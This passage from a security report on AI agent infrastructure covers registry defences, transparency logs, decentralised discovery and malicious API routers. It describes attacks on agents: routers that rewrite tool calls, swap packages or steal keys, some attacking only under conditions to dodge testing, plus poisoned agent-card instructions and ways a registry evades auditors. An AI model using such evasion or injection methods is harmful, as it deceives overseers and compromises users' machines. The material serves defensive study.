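The overlap therefore always includes at least one honest machine.

This protection greatly reduces the number of requests a registry can handle. The machines need several rounds of messages, and in some rounds every machine sends a message to every other. With ten machines, one such round takes 90 messages, while a leader sending a change to its nine followers needs 9. Laws and colleagues found that the replicated system, SAGA-BFT, handled about 1% as many of the most common requests as ordinary SAGA. At that ratio, a registry that could introduce 10,000 pairs of agents a minute would introduce about 100 with this protection.

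The full overhead may be higher, because the benchmark replicated only the database. The researchers argue that the database accounts for most of the overhead. But nine of their 16 attacks came from the controller, and agreement among databases can't stop a controller that ignores it. A complete version would also have to replicate the controller, which requires custom software. The researchers warn that such software is hard to get right and that its bugs have caused the kind of failure it is meant to prevent.

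A small trusted component on each machine can reduce the number of machines needed to tolerate dishonest ones. *Right to History* (2026) describes an earlier system called Attested Append-Only Memory, which gives each machine a protected record that it can add to but not rewrite. The system can then tolerate dishonesty in up to about half of its machines instead of a third, but this reduces performance by about 4%. The operator also has to trust the protected component on every machine.

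Replication also requires the machines to fail independently. If Moltbook had run four copies of its database, all missing the same rules, an attacker could have changed all four. A dishonest company that owned every machine could do the same. To limit trust in the owner, different organisations would have to run the machines, preferably with different software.

### Monitoring by the cloud operator

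Letting the Provider work at full speed and checking its actions shortly afterwards adds much less overhead. In SAGA-MON, the cloud operator runs a separate program called a verifier, which compares two records. One contains every request to the Provider and every response, captured before the requests reach the Provider's own code. The other is the content of the database, which the verifier can read directly from the disk in case the database software misreports it.

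The verifier gives each request a number and looks for a database change with the same number. From these changes, it builds its own picture of what the database should contain. It raises an alarm in the following cases:

- The database changed although nobody requested it.
- The Provider reported success, but no change followed.
- The change differed from the request, for instance because it blocked the wrong agent.
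- The Provider allowed contact that the policy forbade, or refused contact that it allowed.

A change can take a moment to reach the database, so the verifier has to wait before deciding that the Provider ignored a request. Too short a wait raises false alarms about slow changes, while a longer one gives an attack more time to do damage. Laws and colleagues chose the wait by fitting a statistical curve to measured delays between data centres. A wait of 100 milliseconds should almost eliminate false alarms when the controller is on the US east coast and the database is on the west coast.

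In a one-minute test with a dishonest controller, the verifier detected every attack after a short delay, and the system kept about 95% of SAGA's throughput. In this test, the verifier read the records through the database software instead of directly from the disk, so the result doesn't show how well the verifier would detect a dishonest database.

The verifier's rules compare requests with database records. They don't mention the outside service that confirms a user's identity, so a Provider that skipped the identity check might still pass verification. The researchers left this attack out of the test.

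Monitoring moves trust from the Provider to the cloud operator. Alice must trust the operator to keep accurate records and act on alarms, and she can't confirm that it does. Monitoring doesn't help her if a dishonest employee of the operator controls both the Provider and the verifier. The verifier also has access to the unencrypted requests, so it too could leak Alice's passphrase unless the operator removes passphrases from them.

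### Test requests from users

Users who don't trust the cloud operator can test the Provider themselves. In SAGA-AUD, an auditor sends requests whose correct answers are known in advance:

- The auditor tries to register a user with invalid credentials, which the Provider should reject.
- The auditor registers an agent, revokes it and tries to reach it, which should fail.
- The auditor registers two agents whose policies forbid contact and asks for an introduction, which should fail.
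- The auditor registers two agents whose policies allow contact and asks for an introduction, which should succeed.

The time this takes to expose a dishonest Provider depends on how often the Provider attacks. Let a be the probability that it attacks any given request, and q the probability that a check notices an attack on it. One check then catches the Provider with probability aq and misses with probability 1 − aq. If the auditor makes m independent checks per cycle, all of them miss with probability (1 − aq)^m. The probability that at least one succeeds is

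s = 1 − (1 − aq)^m

On average, it takes 1/s cycles to get the first success, just as it takes an average of six rolls to get a six on a die. If each cycle lasts d seconds, then

expected detection time = d ÷ [1 − (1 − aq)^m]

In Laws and colleagues' test, a cycle lasted 15 seconds, and every check noticed any attack on it, so q was 1. Only three of the four checks could succeed, because the Provider in this test did not attack the identity check. The Provider attacked 30% of requests, which gives

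15 ÷ (1 − 0.7³) = 15 ÷ 0.657 ≈ 23 seconds

The same formula gives the results for a less aggressive Provider. The last column assumes that other users send 100 requests a second.

| Requests attacked | Chance of detection per cycle | Expected detection time | Attacks on other users by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65.7% | 23 seconds | about 685 |
| 1% | 2.97% | 505 seconds | about 505 |
| 0.1% | 0.30% | 83 minutes | about 500 |

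Attacking less often lets the Provider go undetected for longer, but it doesn't increase the number of successful attacks. That number depends mainly on the ratio of ordinary requests to test requests. In the researchers' speed tests, a quarter of all traffic was auditing, and throughput fell to about 85% of SAGA's. At that ratio, if every test request could reveal an attack, a Provider that attacked at random would hit about three ordinary requests before it hit a test.

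The detection times are averages, and an unlucky auditor would wait much longer. To be 99% sure of catching a Provider that attacks 1% of requests, the auditor needs 459 checks, which take about 38 minutes. A Provider that wants a 90% chance of going undetected for one minute, with four effective checks every 15 seconds, can attack only about 0.7% of requests.

All of this assumes that the Provider can't recognise the auditors. Laws and colleagues recommend that auditors use ordinary software and network addresses, vary their timing and imitate normal behaviour. But ordinary users don't register and revoke agents every 15 seconds, so the frequent checks that make detection fast could also reveal the auditors. Many people could share the work, each testing only occasionally. They would need to be real people, since SAGA ties each account to a person.

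### A mixture of defences

Laws and colleagues' fourth design, SAGA-HYB, divides users and agents among several separate Providers, called shards. Agents that handle sensitive data go on a shard that requires agreement among its machines, while the rest go on faster, monitored shards. A compromised shard can harm only its own users, so an attacker who takes over one of ten equal shards gets about a tenth of the records.

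For the delays below, the researchers placed the two agents in Europe and Asia, the controller on the US east coast and the database on the west coast:

| Design | Throughput compared with SAGA | Added delay | What users still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | 100% | 0.323 s | The Provider |
| Agreement among machines | about 1% | 2.452 s | More than two thirds of the machines |
| Monitoring | about 95% | 0.33–0.34 s | The cloud operator and its verifier |
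| Auditing | about 85% | 0.33–0.34 s | The Provider's inability to recognise auditors |
| Hybrid, with one shard in ten requiring agreement | Depends on the mixture | 0.632 s on average | Whatever the user's own shard requires, and the router |

The hybrid's average delay combines two very different waits, about 2.5 seconds for users on the shard that requires agreement and about 0.4 seconds for the others. The router that sends each request to the right shard could also block or misdirect requests.

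Even 2.5 seconds may be acceptable for a sensitive task. When two agents arranged a meeting using GPT-5.4-mini, the language model took 8.3 seconds, and agreement among machines raised the total time from 9.2 to 11.4 seconds. The loss of throughput is a bigger problem, because a company may not want to pay for about a hundred times as many servers.

### Data the Provider leaks

None of these defences stops the Provider from copying the data it stores. Agreement among machines ensures that they make the correct changes, but each machine still holds the records and can leak them, so adding machines gives an intruder more places to find the data. The verifier can't detect a dishonest employee photographing a screen, and a test request gets the same correct answer whether or not the Provider has kept a copy.

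The only reliable protection is to give the Provider less information. In SAGA, for example, a dishonest Provider can save Alice's passphrase before hashing it and try it on her other accounts. Alice already has a private key for signing, so a revised design could let her log in by signing a random number from the Provider. The Provider would then never receive a passphrase, though it would still see the same metadata.

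### Lies told to one person

The formula for auditing also assumes that the Provider treats test accounts like everyone else. In Laws and colleagues' experiment, the attacks hit users indiscriminately. But an attacker who wants to reach Bob has no reason to attack anyone else. The Provider can answer every other request honestly and break the rules only when Mallory's agent asks for Bob's agent.

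The probability of an attack on an auditor's request is then zero, so s is also zero and the auditor never detects the attack, however many checks they run. The Provider only has to recognise Mallory and Bob, not the auditors. Bob could test his own agent, but his tests would come from accounts other than Mallory's, so the Provider would answer them correctly.

Agreement among machines would prevent this attack, and monitoring would detect it, because both cover every request. But Bob would have to trust most of the machines or the cloud operator. If he trusts neither, he needs a way to see what the Provider has told other people about him.

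### Public logs that a victim can check

Website owners have the same problem, since they might never see a certificate that an authority gave to an impostor. Certificate Transparency puts each new certificate in a public log that can only grow, so owners can look for certificates they never requested.

Most of these logs use a Merkle tree, which summarises any number of records in one short code called the root. In a log of eight records, the operator computes a hash of each record, which is a short code that changes if the record changes. It then hashes the codes in pairs to get four new codes, and repeats this to get two codes and then the root. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the code for record 4, the combined code for records 1 and 2, and the combined code for records 5 to 8. Anyone can hash record 3, combine the result with these codes, and check that they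 produce the root. Doubling the number of records adds one code to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million records needs about 20 codes.

A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. The operator therefore can't remove or change an old record without altering the root that people have already seen. *Right to History* cites a calculation that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof.

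A log helps only if someone reads it. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the certificate authority Fina issued twelve unauthorized certificates for one of Cloudflare's internet addresses between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare learned of them only around the start of September 2025, through its programme for reporting security flaws and a Certificate Transparency mailing list. It found no evidence of misuse. Cloudflare runs Certificate Transparency logs itself, but iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* quotes its admission that "we failed three times". One reason was that its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses.

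Messaging companies, including WhatsApp and Proton Mail (*DKVE*, 2026), use similar logs for the keys that encrypt people's messages. This practice is called key transparency. *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes how it works. Bob's phone regularly looks up the keys listed under his name. When Alice wants to write to Bob, her phone looks up the same entry and checks the proof. If the company adds a false key to read their messages, Bob's phone detects a key it never created.

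The company could try to show Alice a log with the false key and Bob a log without it. But each phone remembers the last root it saw and accepts only later logs that extend it. The company would have to keep the two versions separate forever, and McMillion describes three ways to discover the difference:

- An outside auditor checks the log and signs its root. Alice and Bob must trust the auditor not to sign two versions.
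- Alice's phone also asks for the root anonymously. The company doesn't know which version to send, so it will probably send the wrong one sooner or later.
- Alice and Bob compare roots directly, for example by scanning a code. This works for everyone only if the comparisons eventually connect all users. Otherwise, the company can show separate versions to groups that never compare.

Two different signed roots also prove to everyone else that the company cheated, but an auditor who gets a wrong answer from SAGA's Provider may be unable to prove it to others.

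*One Protocol to Rule Them All?* (2023) points out that with key transparency, a false key still works until someone notices it. An attacker might read Bob's messages for a day if his phone checks for false keys once a day, or for a month if he loses the phone for that long. But the delay before detection depends on how often Bob checks, and it doesn't increase when the attacker targets only him.

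SAGA has no such log. Its signatures can't stop the Provider and the certificate authority from working together to issue a false key in Bob's name, but a log could protect him even then. Bob couldn't tell from a log of keys alone that the Provider had ignored his contact policy, so the Provider would also have to log introductions. Each time it gave out one of Bob's one-time keys, it would add an entry under his name recording which agent received it. Bob's agent would refuse any one-time key that came without proof of an entry. The Provider then couldn't let Mallory's agent in without recording the introduction where Bob could see it.

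The Provider could wrongly refuse an introduction and leave it out of the log. Alice would then have to tell Bob some other way that her agent couldn't reach his. The log would also reveal who contacts Bob unless it hid those entries from other people. In McMillion's design, the log scrambles names and shows an entry's content only to people with permission to look it up. An outside auditor can see how many changes were made and roughly when, but not whose they are.

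In *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) propose a public log for agents. A registration authority confirms that an agent's owner controls a particular web domain, then records the agent's registration and any later renewal or revocation in the log. GoDaddy, the domain company where Courtney works, says it has built a production registry with such a log. A domain's owner could use the log to find an agent that someone had registered under that domain without permission. The log doesn't record introductions, so it wouldn't show whether a registry had followed Bob's contact policy.

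Other agents can choose whether to check this log before they connect. If an agent can't reach the log, it records the failure and relies on certificates and domain records instead. An attacker who can block access to the log can therefore remove its protection when the agent needs it. An agent about to send a large payment would be safer waiting until it can reach the log.

Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees fail if the operators of the registry and the log work together, and that one company may run both. They propose publishing the log's root on a separate shared ledger that neither operator controls. This would make old entries hard to rewrite, but a dishonest company could still add a new false registration. The domain's owner would have to notice it, which Cloudflare failed to do with its certificates.

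## Finding and identifying agents without a central registry

A public log can expose a dishonest registry, but agents still depend on the registry every time they look up another agent. Some designers would rather do without a registry.

If one company introduces all agents to each other, its records show who contacted whom, and a single break-in or court order could reveal everyone's contacts. The company can also refuse to list an agent, perhaps because a competitor owns it, and a business whose customers arrive through agents would then lose them. If the company's service fails, no agent can meet a new one. Running the registry on several machines helps with outages but doesn't stop the company from watching or excluding people.

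Email works without a central company to introduce Alice's mail server to Bob's, and if Alice owns the domain in her address, she can change providers and keep the address. *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares its proposed design to email. It also adopts a "principle of least trust", which combines zero trust with least privilege.

Without a registry, Alice's agent still has to learn where to reach Bob's agent, what that agent can do, and whether to trust it. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* treats these as separate problems, and a design can solve the first two without solving the third.

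### Agent cards on a company's own domain

Under the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), an agent describes itself in an agent card. This is a short file with its name, owner, skills, network address and login requirements. Version 1.0, the current one, gives the file a fixed location on the owner's web domain. If Bob's company owns `supplier.example`, Alice's agent can find his like this:

1. It looks up `supplier.example` in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses.
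2. It connects to the server over TLS and checks the server's certificate.
3. It downloads the card from `/.well-known/agent-card.json`.
4. It checks the card's signature, if there is one.
5. It sends a request to the address on the card, with the credentials the card asks for.

This works only if Alice's agent already knows the domain. To search for companies that rent out meeting rooms, it needs a catalogue, and A2A doesn't define a standard one. In *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) concludes that companies with many agents must build or buy an index, but a bought index is another central provider.

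Alice now trusts the domain system instead of a registry. That includes the registrar, which records who owns `supplier.example`, and the certificate authorities her agent accepts. If Mallory tricks the registrar into transferring the domain, she can obtain a valid certificate and publish her own card.

A signature might not stop Mallory. A signed card can state where to download the key that verifies it, and Ghumare's sample code puts that key on the agent's own domain, so Mallory could replace the card and the key together. Alice's agent would notice only if it had kept the old key. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows agents to sign cards and keep old keys but requires neither.

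A correct signature doesn't show that the signer is trustworthy, so Ghumare advises deciding separately whether to deal with the organisation behind the key. He also cites two attacks described by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In "shadowing", Mallory copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the network address. In "context poisoning", she hides instructions in the card's skill description, which Alice's agent reads while deciding whom to contact.

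Bob's agent also has to identify Alice's. A2A requires Bob's agent to authenticate every request but lets each agent specify the method in its card. In the specification's sample card, the method is logging in through Google. Agents can therefore find each other without a registry and still depend on one company to confirm who they are.

*Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, criticizes the cards for exposing all of an agent's capabilities during discovery. A2A partly addresses this by letting an agent keep its public card brief and show a second, fuller card only to callers who have logged in.

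### Identifiers that companies host themselves

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) removes the need for a shared login. It gives each agent a decentralised identifier (DID), which is a name linked to a public key. The owner can publish the key without asking a registry. ANP's version, `did:wba`, puts the key on a web domain. For example, `did:wba:company.example:alice` refers to the file `did.json` in the `alice` folder of `company.example`. The file contains the agent's public key and can link to a description of the agent.

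A draft from a W3C Community Group, a forum for developing ideas for web standards, sets out how agents use these identifiers:

1. Alice's agent downloads a list of the public agents on Bob's domain, or finds Bob's through a search service.
2. It connects to Bob's server over TLS and checks the certificate.
3. It signs a short text containing its own identifier, Bob's domain, the time and a single-use number, and sends this with its first request.
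4. Bob's server downloads Alice's `did.json` and uses the key in it to check the signature.
5. The server returns an access token, which Alice's agent attaches to later requests.

Including Bob's domain in the signed text prevents Bob's server from forwarding it to another service and posing as Alice's agent there.

Alice and Bob need no account with a common provider, but they still rely on domains. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) notes that `did:wba` works with the existing web and DNS infrastructure, which makes it easy to adopt. This also lets whoever runs the web server at `company.example` replace Alice's key and act in her name. If she leaves the company, she loses the identifier. She controls it fully only if she owns the domain and runs the server.

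Other identifiers use a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, instead of domains. *The Aegis Protocol* (2025) proposes a system built on Bitcoin in which an agent can create its own identity without a registrar. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a rival protocol, objects that blockchain lookups add delay and can fail when the blockchain is unavailable. Delays and failed lookups both matter to agents that delegate many tasks.

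The W3C draft for ANP is unfinished and not a standard. The underlying DID standard is further along, and its version 1.1 became a candidate recommendation in March 2026. However, *AIP* describes adoption as limited. The payments company Block dropped its DID project in late 2024 because people found the digital wallets awkward, though agents wouldn't have that difficulty.

### Credentials from an issuer

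A DID shows that Alice's agent holds a certain key, but not that Alice works for a real company or that the company pays its bills. *AIP* calls trust in DIDs circular, because Bob needs some outside reason to trust the identifier.

A verifiable credential can help show who an agent's identifier belongs to. For example, a trade association could sign a statement that Alice's identifier belongs to one of its members. Bob's agent would check the statement much as it checks a certificate. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes NANDA, a framework that attaches such credentials to agents' descriptions. Without such credentials, a hostile agent can claim abilities it lacks or copy the identity of a reputable service.

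Bob now has to trust the association, which could certify an impostor or refuse to certify an honest business, but he can choose which issuers to accept. The association doesn't need to know whom Alice's agent contacts, whereas a registry's operator learns this at every introduction. But the association does learn some of this if Bob's agent asks it each time whether the credential is still valid.

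### A directory spread over many machines

Cards and DIDs are most useful when Alice already knows whom she wants to contact. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello, Pandey and Polic, 2025) describes a directory, designed at Cisco, that lets agents search for other agents by skill. Several organisations store the agents' records, and the index that locates them is a distributed hash table, a lookup table divided among many machines with none in charge.

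The method for dividing the table, Kademlia, gives every machine and every entry a number. Each entry goes to the machines whose numbers are closest to its own. To measure the distance, Kademlia writes both numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever their digits differ. If the entry for "room booking" has the number 1011, the distances are:

| Machine | Digits that differ from 1011 | Distance |
|---|---|---|
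| 1010 | 0001 | 1 |
| 1111 | 0100 | 4 |
| 0011 | 1000 | 8 |

Machine 1010 is the closest, so it stores the entry. A machine that doesn't have the entry refers the searcher to machines closer to it. Each referral roughly halves the remaining distance, so a search among a million machines takes about 20 steps at most.

The entry leads to a list of agents with that skill. Alice's agent can narrow the list to those that also appear on another list, such as the one for healthcare. It then looks up where each remaining agent's record is stored and downloads it. Each record's identifier is a hash of its contents, so Alice's agent can recompute the hash to detect any change.

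The machines that hold the directory therefore can't alter a record unnoticed, but they can hide it or return an old list. They also see what people search for. The directory treats a missing list for a field such as healthcare as no restriction, so if a hostile machine hides the healthcare list, Alice's agent gets room-booking agents from every field. The agent can catch this by checking the field stated in each record.

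The hash also doesn't show who wrote the record. Publishers can add a signature through Sigstore. Its public service issues a short-lived certificate to someone who logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or GitHub account. Anyone who relies on these signatures has to trust Sigstore and the login provider, although Muscariello and colleagues want to avoid centralised trust.

*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) says the directory solves Zooko's triangle, the problem of making names decentralised, secure and human-readable at the same time. This claim seems too strong, because a readable description such as "books meeting rooms" could fit hundreds of agents, and the hash that identifies a single record is too long to remember.

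### One person with many identities

A new user of such a directory might choose among hundreds of agents by their ratings. This invites a Sybil attack, in which one party creates many identities and passes them off as different people.

Suppose 40 honest users have rated two room-booking agents. Mallory's agent satisfied 10 of them and a rival satisfied 36, so their approval ratings are 25% and 90%. Mallory then creates s false identities, each of which approves of her agent and disapproves of the rival. Her agent takes the lead when

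(10 + s) ÷ (40 + s) > 36 ÷ (40 + s)

This requires s to be greater than 26. With 27 false identities, Mallory's agent has 37 approvals out of 67 (55%) and the rival has 36 (54%). With 4,000 honest users whose opinions were split in the same proportions, she would need 2,601 false identities, which a simple program could create.

Under `did:wba`, one domain can host any number of identifiers, so Mallory might pay for only one domain. If the directory instead counted one vote per domain, 27 votes would cost her $270 at $10 per domain, but a company with thousands of employees would have only one vote.

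In 2002, Microsoft researcher John Douceur described the Sybil attack, in which one participant poses as many. He argued that under realistic conditions this is always possible unless a central authority vouches for identities. The usual remedies tend to bring such an authority back.

One remedy is proof of personhood, which means checking that each identity belongs to a different human. An organisation has to carry out the checks, for example by examining passports, and record who has already enrolled. It can turn people away or enrol people who don't exist. SAGA already depends on an outside identity service for these checks.

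Charging a fee for each identity makes false identities expensive, but honest users have to pay it too. If winning the vote is worth $1,000 to Mallory, each of her 27 identities has to cost more than $37 to make the attack unprofitable. The 40 honest users would then pay a total of almost $1,500. Someone must also set the fee and confirm the payments. A system could instead require a long calculation for each new identity. Nobody would have to collect payments, but whoever owns the most computers would have an advantage.

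The directory could also count only votes from people with a credential from a known issuer. Whoever chooses the accepted issuers then decides who may vote. Accepting more issuers makes it harder to exclude anyone, but it also raises the chance that one is careless, and Mallory could collect an identity from each.

These gatekeepers are still less powerful than a central registry if they check each person once and take no part in later introductions. Alice can also avoid them by relying only on ratings from people she knows. Mallory's false identities then have no effect, but a good new agent that nobody Alice knows has tried will struggle to get its first customer.

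### Blocking and removing a rogue agent

Without a registry, Bob has to enforce his own contact policy, and nobody can remove a rogue agent from the whole network at once:

| Design | How Bob blocks Mallory's agent | How someone removes it for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Central registry, as in SAGA | The registry refuses to introduce it | The registry revokes it, though tokens it already holds may still work |
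| A2A | Bob's server refuses its requests | Its owner takes down the card, though other agents may keep copies |
| ANP | Bob's server refuses its identifier | Its host removes the key, though existing tokens work until they expire |
| AGNTCY | Bob's agent ignores its record | A publisher issues a new list without it, though old copies of the list may remain |

When Bob enforces the policy himself, a block takes effect as soon as his server applies it, and no outside company can read or ignore the policy. But his server's address is public, so the server has to turn away unwelcome requests itself. It should do this in ordinary software, before the language model reads anything.

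Blocking one identity also does little to stop someone who can create more. As under SAGA, Bob is safer with a policy that lists the people or organisations he accepts.

Removing an agent for everyone is easiest when its owner cooperates, but even then the removal may not take effect immediately. Suppose a thief steals the private key of Alice's agent, and her company deletes the matching public key from its website. If Bob's server keeps a copy of the public key for a day, it could accept the stolen key for almost 24 hours after the deletion. It might then issue a token that lasts a day, as in the W3C draft's example, so the thief could have access for nearly 48 hours.

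If the owner is the attacker, someone else has to act. A registrar could suspend Mallory's domain, but this would also cut off any honest agents on it. A registrar is also poorly placed to judge whether an agent has behaved badly. An issuer could revoke her agent's credential, but this would affect only parties that require the credential and check whether it is still valid.

### The case for a registry

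People who favour a registry can point out that the alternatives also rely on central parties. Agents that search by skill need a catalogue or search service, and those that check identities often rely on a few certificate authorities or login companies. Similarly, anyone can run an email server, but a few large providers largely decide, through their spam filters, whether its messages arrive. With a registry, users at least know who made the decision and where to complain.

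According to the A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A*, the operator of a curated registry can vet agents, let users search by skill, apply access rules in one place and show different details to different callers. These are useful advantages for a company that wants its employees' agents to deal only with approved suppliers.

A registry can also detect attacks that no single victim would recognise. Suppose Mallory controls 500 agents that each ask a different supplier one harmless question, and the answers together reveal a customer's plans. Each supplier gets only one ordinary request, but a registry receives introduction requests from 500 new agents, all for the same customer's suppliers.

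Here, protecting privacy conflicts with detecting attackers. The records that could expose Mallory's agents also expose everyone else's contacts, and hiding contacts from a central observer makes it easier for attackers to coordinate unseen. Security can also conflict with usefulness. Agents that can discuss anything in ordinary language can handle tasks nobody planned for, but they can also collude in secret or pass on malicious instructions. Restricting them to fixed forms of message reduces both the danger and the range of tasks. Removing the registry doesn't settle either conflict, and it leaves nobody able to set a common rule.

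There is little evidence on how the designs compare under attack. The SAGA paper reports measurements of its delays and tests with hostile agents. A2A has the most visible support, with more than 150 organisations behind it according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the project. It also has tools for checking that software follows the protocol, but neither the support nor the tools show how often agents accept a false card. For AGNTCY, Muscariello and colleagues give slower growth in search times than in the number of records as a design goal, not a measured result. A fair comparison would expose each design to the same attackers and record how many unwanted requests reached Bob, how long it took to remove a rogue agent, and how much each party learned about people's contacts.

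Until then, the choice depends mostly on who already governs the agents. A company that runs a registry for its own agents adds little new dependence, because it already controls them. Members of a shared platform have already agreed to trust its operator with some tasks. In what Reid and colleagues call open environments, no organisation has an obvious claim to run the registry.

Agents whose owners don't know each other could still use a catalogue to find each other without relying on it for identity. Alice's agent could get Bob's domain from the catalogue and then download his agent's card from that domain. The catalogue could hide Bob's agent, but it couldn't pass off a false card as his unless it also controlled his domain. But it could give Alice's agent a similar-looking domain that belongs to Mallory, so for an important contact Alice should get the domain from Bob himself.

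## API routers that can read and rewrite an agent's traffic

An agent that finds its peers without a registry still needs a language model, and it often reaches one through an API router. A router lets developers use models from many companies with one account and one key, and switch to another model when one is unavailable. Some routers charge less than the model companies do, and some serve countries where the companies restrict access. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, count more than 400 models from over 60 providers on OpenRouter, a large router.

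### Two encrypted connections

When an agent connects directly to a model company, TLS protects the traffic between them. To use a router, a developer replaces the company's address in the agent's settings with the router's. The agent's encrypted connection then ends at the router, which decrypts the request, chooses a model company and opens a second encrypted connection to it. The answer comes back the same way. Even if both connections are secure, the router has the whole conversation in plain text.

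The router can read and rewrite traffic without breaking encryption or forging a certificate, because the developer chose to connect to it. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, point out that users agree to let the router read their traffic but never agree to let it change what their agents do. Technically, the same access allows both. The agent treats whatever arrives as the model's answer and has no way to check that it is.

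A request may also pass through several routers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post, gives the example of a developer who buys model access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. That reseller gets its access from a larger reseller, which uses OpenRouter, which forwards the request to the model host. All three intermediaries can read and change the traffic, but the developer sees only the one they configured. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* adds that one compromised router can alter a command without the others detecting it.

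### One request from a coding agent

Suppose Alice asks her coding agent to repair a program that no longer builds. The agent sends the model her request, its own instructions, a list of the tools it can use and the relevant files. The model replies with a short explanation and a tool call, a structured instruction to use a particular tool. In this case, the model requests a command that installs a missing software package. The agent runs the command, sends the output to the model and waits for the next tool call.

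| What passes through the router | What the router can learn | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's request and the agent's instructions | What she is working on and how her company has set up the agent | It could add an instruction or remove a safety rule |
| Files and the output of commands | Her source code, and any passwords in it | It could show the model a false test result |
| The key that pays for access | The key itself | It could use a key that belongs to Alice for other people's requests |
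| The model's explanation | How the work is going | It could make the explanation fit an altered command |
| The tool call | What the agent is about to do | It could replace the command or the package |
| The count of tokens used | How much Alice uses the model | It could overstate the count and charge her more |

The tool call is the most dangerous part to alter, because the agent may run it immediately, on Alice's computer and with her authority. Unlike prompt injection, this attack works even if the model answers correctly, because the router can replace the answer afterwards, so training the model to resist malicious instructions doesn't help.

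### Four kinds of attack

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, describe two basic attacks, altering tool calls and stealing secrets, and two variations on the first that make it harder to catch:

- The router alters a tool call but keeps its format valid, so the agent accepts it.
- The router swaps the package in an installation command for a malicious one, often with a very similar name. The command still downloads from the usual source, so a check on web addresses finds nothing wrong.
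- The router alters tool calls only under chosen conditions, such as after a certain number of requests, and behaves honestly the rest of the time.
- The router copies passwords, keys and other secrets from the traffic. It changes nothing, so Alice has nothing to notice.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that all four depend on access to the plain text. A router can also cheat by sending requests to a cheaper model than the one it advertises.

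### What 428 routers did

Liu and colleagues tested 28 paid routers, bought from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted on Shopify, and 400 free ones collected from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, which draws on the full paper, they connected a coding agent to each router and gave the agent programming tasks. They ran every returned tool call in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they could watch for unexpected connections and file changes. They counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it inserted a command or package that an attacker controlled.

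They also sent canary credentials through the routers. These are working keys that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any later use meant that the key had leaked.

| What the router did | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Injected it only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted key for Amazon's cloud service | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

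One of the two routers that attacked conditionally waited until it had handled 50 requests. The other attacked only agents that ran commands without asking their users, and only on projects written in Rust or Go. A customer who tested either router with ten requests from an agent that asked for approval would have seen nothing wrong. The wallet attracted a thief even though it held less than $50.

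About 2% of the routers injected code, but this is a minimum. The researchers may not have met the conditions that would have triggered other attacks, and a canary key exposes a thief only if the thief uses it.

The paid sample is too small to show whether paying makes a router safer. With one attacker among 28, the true rate of injection could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 18%, even if the sample were random. If paid routers used stolen cloud keys as often as free ones, a sample of 28 would contain no cases about 30% of the time. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language markets and communities, and the study left out services for large companies, so its rates may not apply elsewhere.

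An honest router can also expose its users. Liu and colleagues leaked one of their own OpenAI keys where router operators would find it. Other people used the key to generate 100 million tokens, exposing more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers also set up poorly secured decoy routers, which strangers then built into their own chains. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and received 99 credentials from 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions (91%), the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so a malicious operator could easily have run commands on the users' computers. Users who had configured a different router couldn't have known that their traffic would reach a decoy.

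Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in the later study *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and confirmed no malicious additions in 3,332 responses to coding and setup requests. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because if 2% of routers injected code, a random sample of 20 would contain none about two thirds of the time. The researchers also chose routers with English websites that accepted credit cards or PayPal, and sent them separate, harmless requests, which would not trigger an attack that waits for an agent working on its own.

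Wu and colleagues did find less obvious problems. Four routers returned tool calls even though the requests had tools switched off, but none did so when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request, and at least one charged for the extra tokens. A router could be adding hidden text to each request or inflating the count, and a customer can't tell which.

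### Whether agents carry out altered commands

A malicious tool call does harm only if the agent runs it. In July 2026, Fu and colleagues tested whether four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) would refuse to run such calls. The agents worked on three real bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of problems from public software projects. The researchers recorded the model's responses and replayed them through their own router, so the runs differed only in what the router changed.

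They wrote 400 malicious tool calls, divided equally among running hostile code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and adding harmful packages. In each run, the router inserted one of these calls at a random point, using one of four methods. The crudest method replaced the model's whole response, while the subtlest generated a new response whose explanation matched the malicious action. With 400 calls and three bugs, each agent faced 1,200 attacks by each method.

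The agents blocked none of the attacks, not even the crudest. The researchers had set the agents to run commands without asking, as many developers do, so nothing checked a command before it ran.

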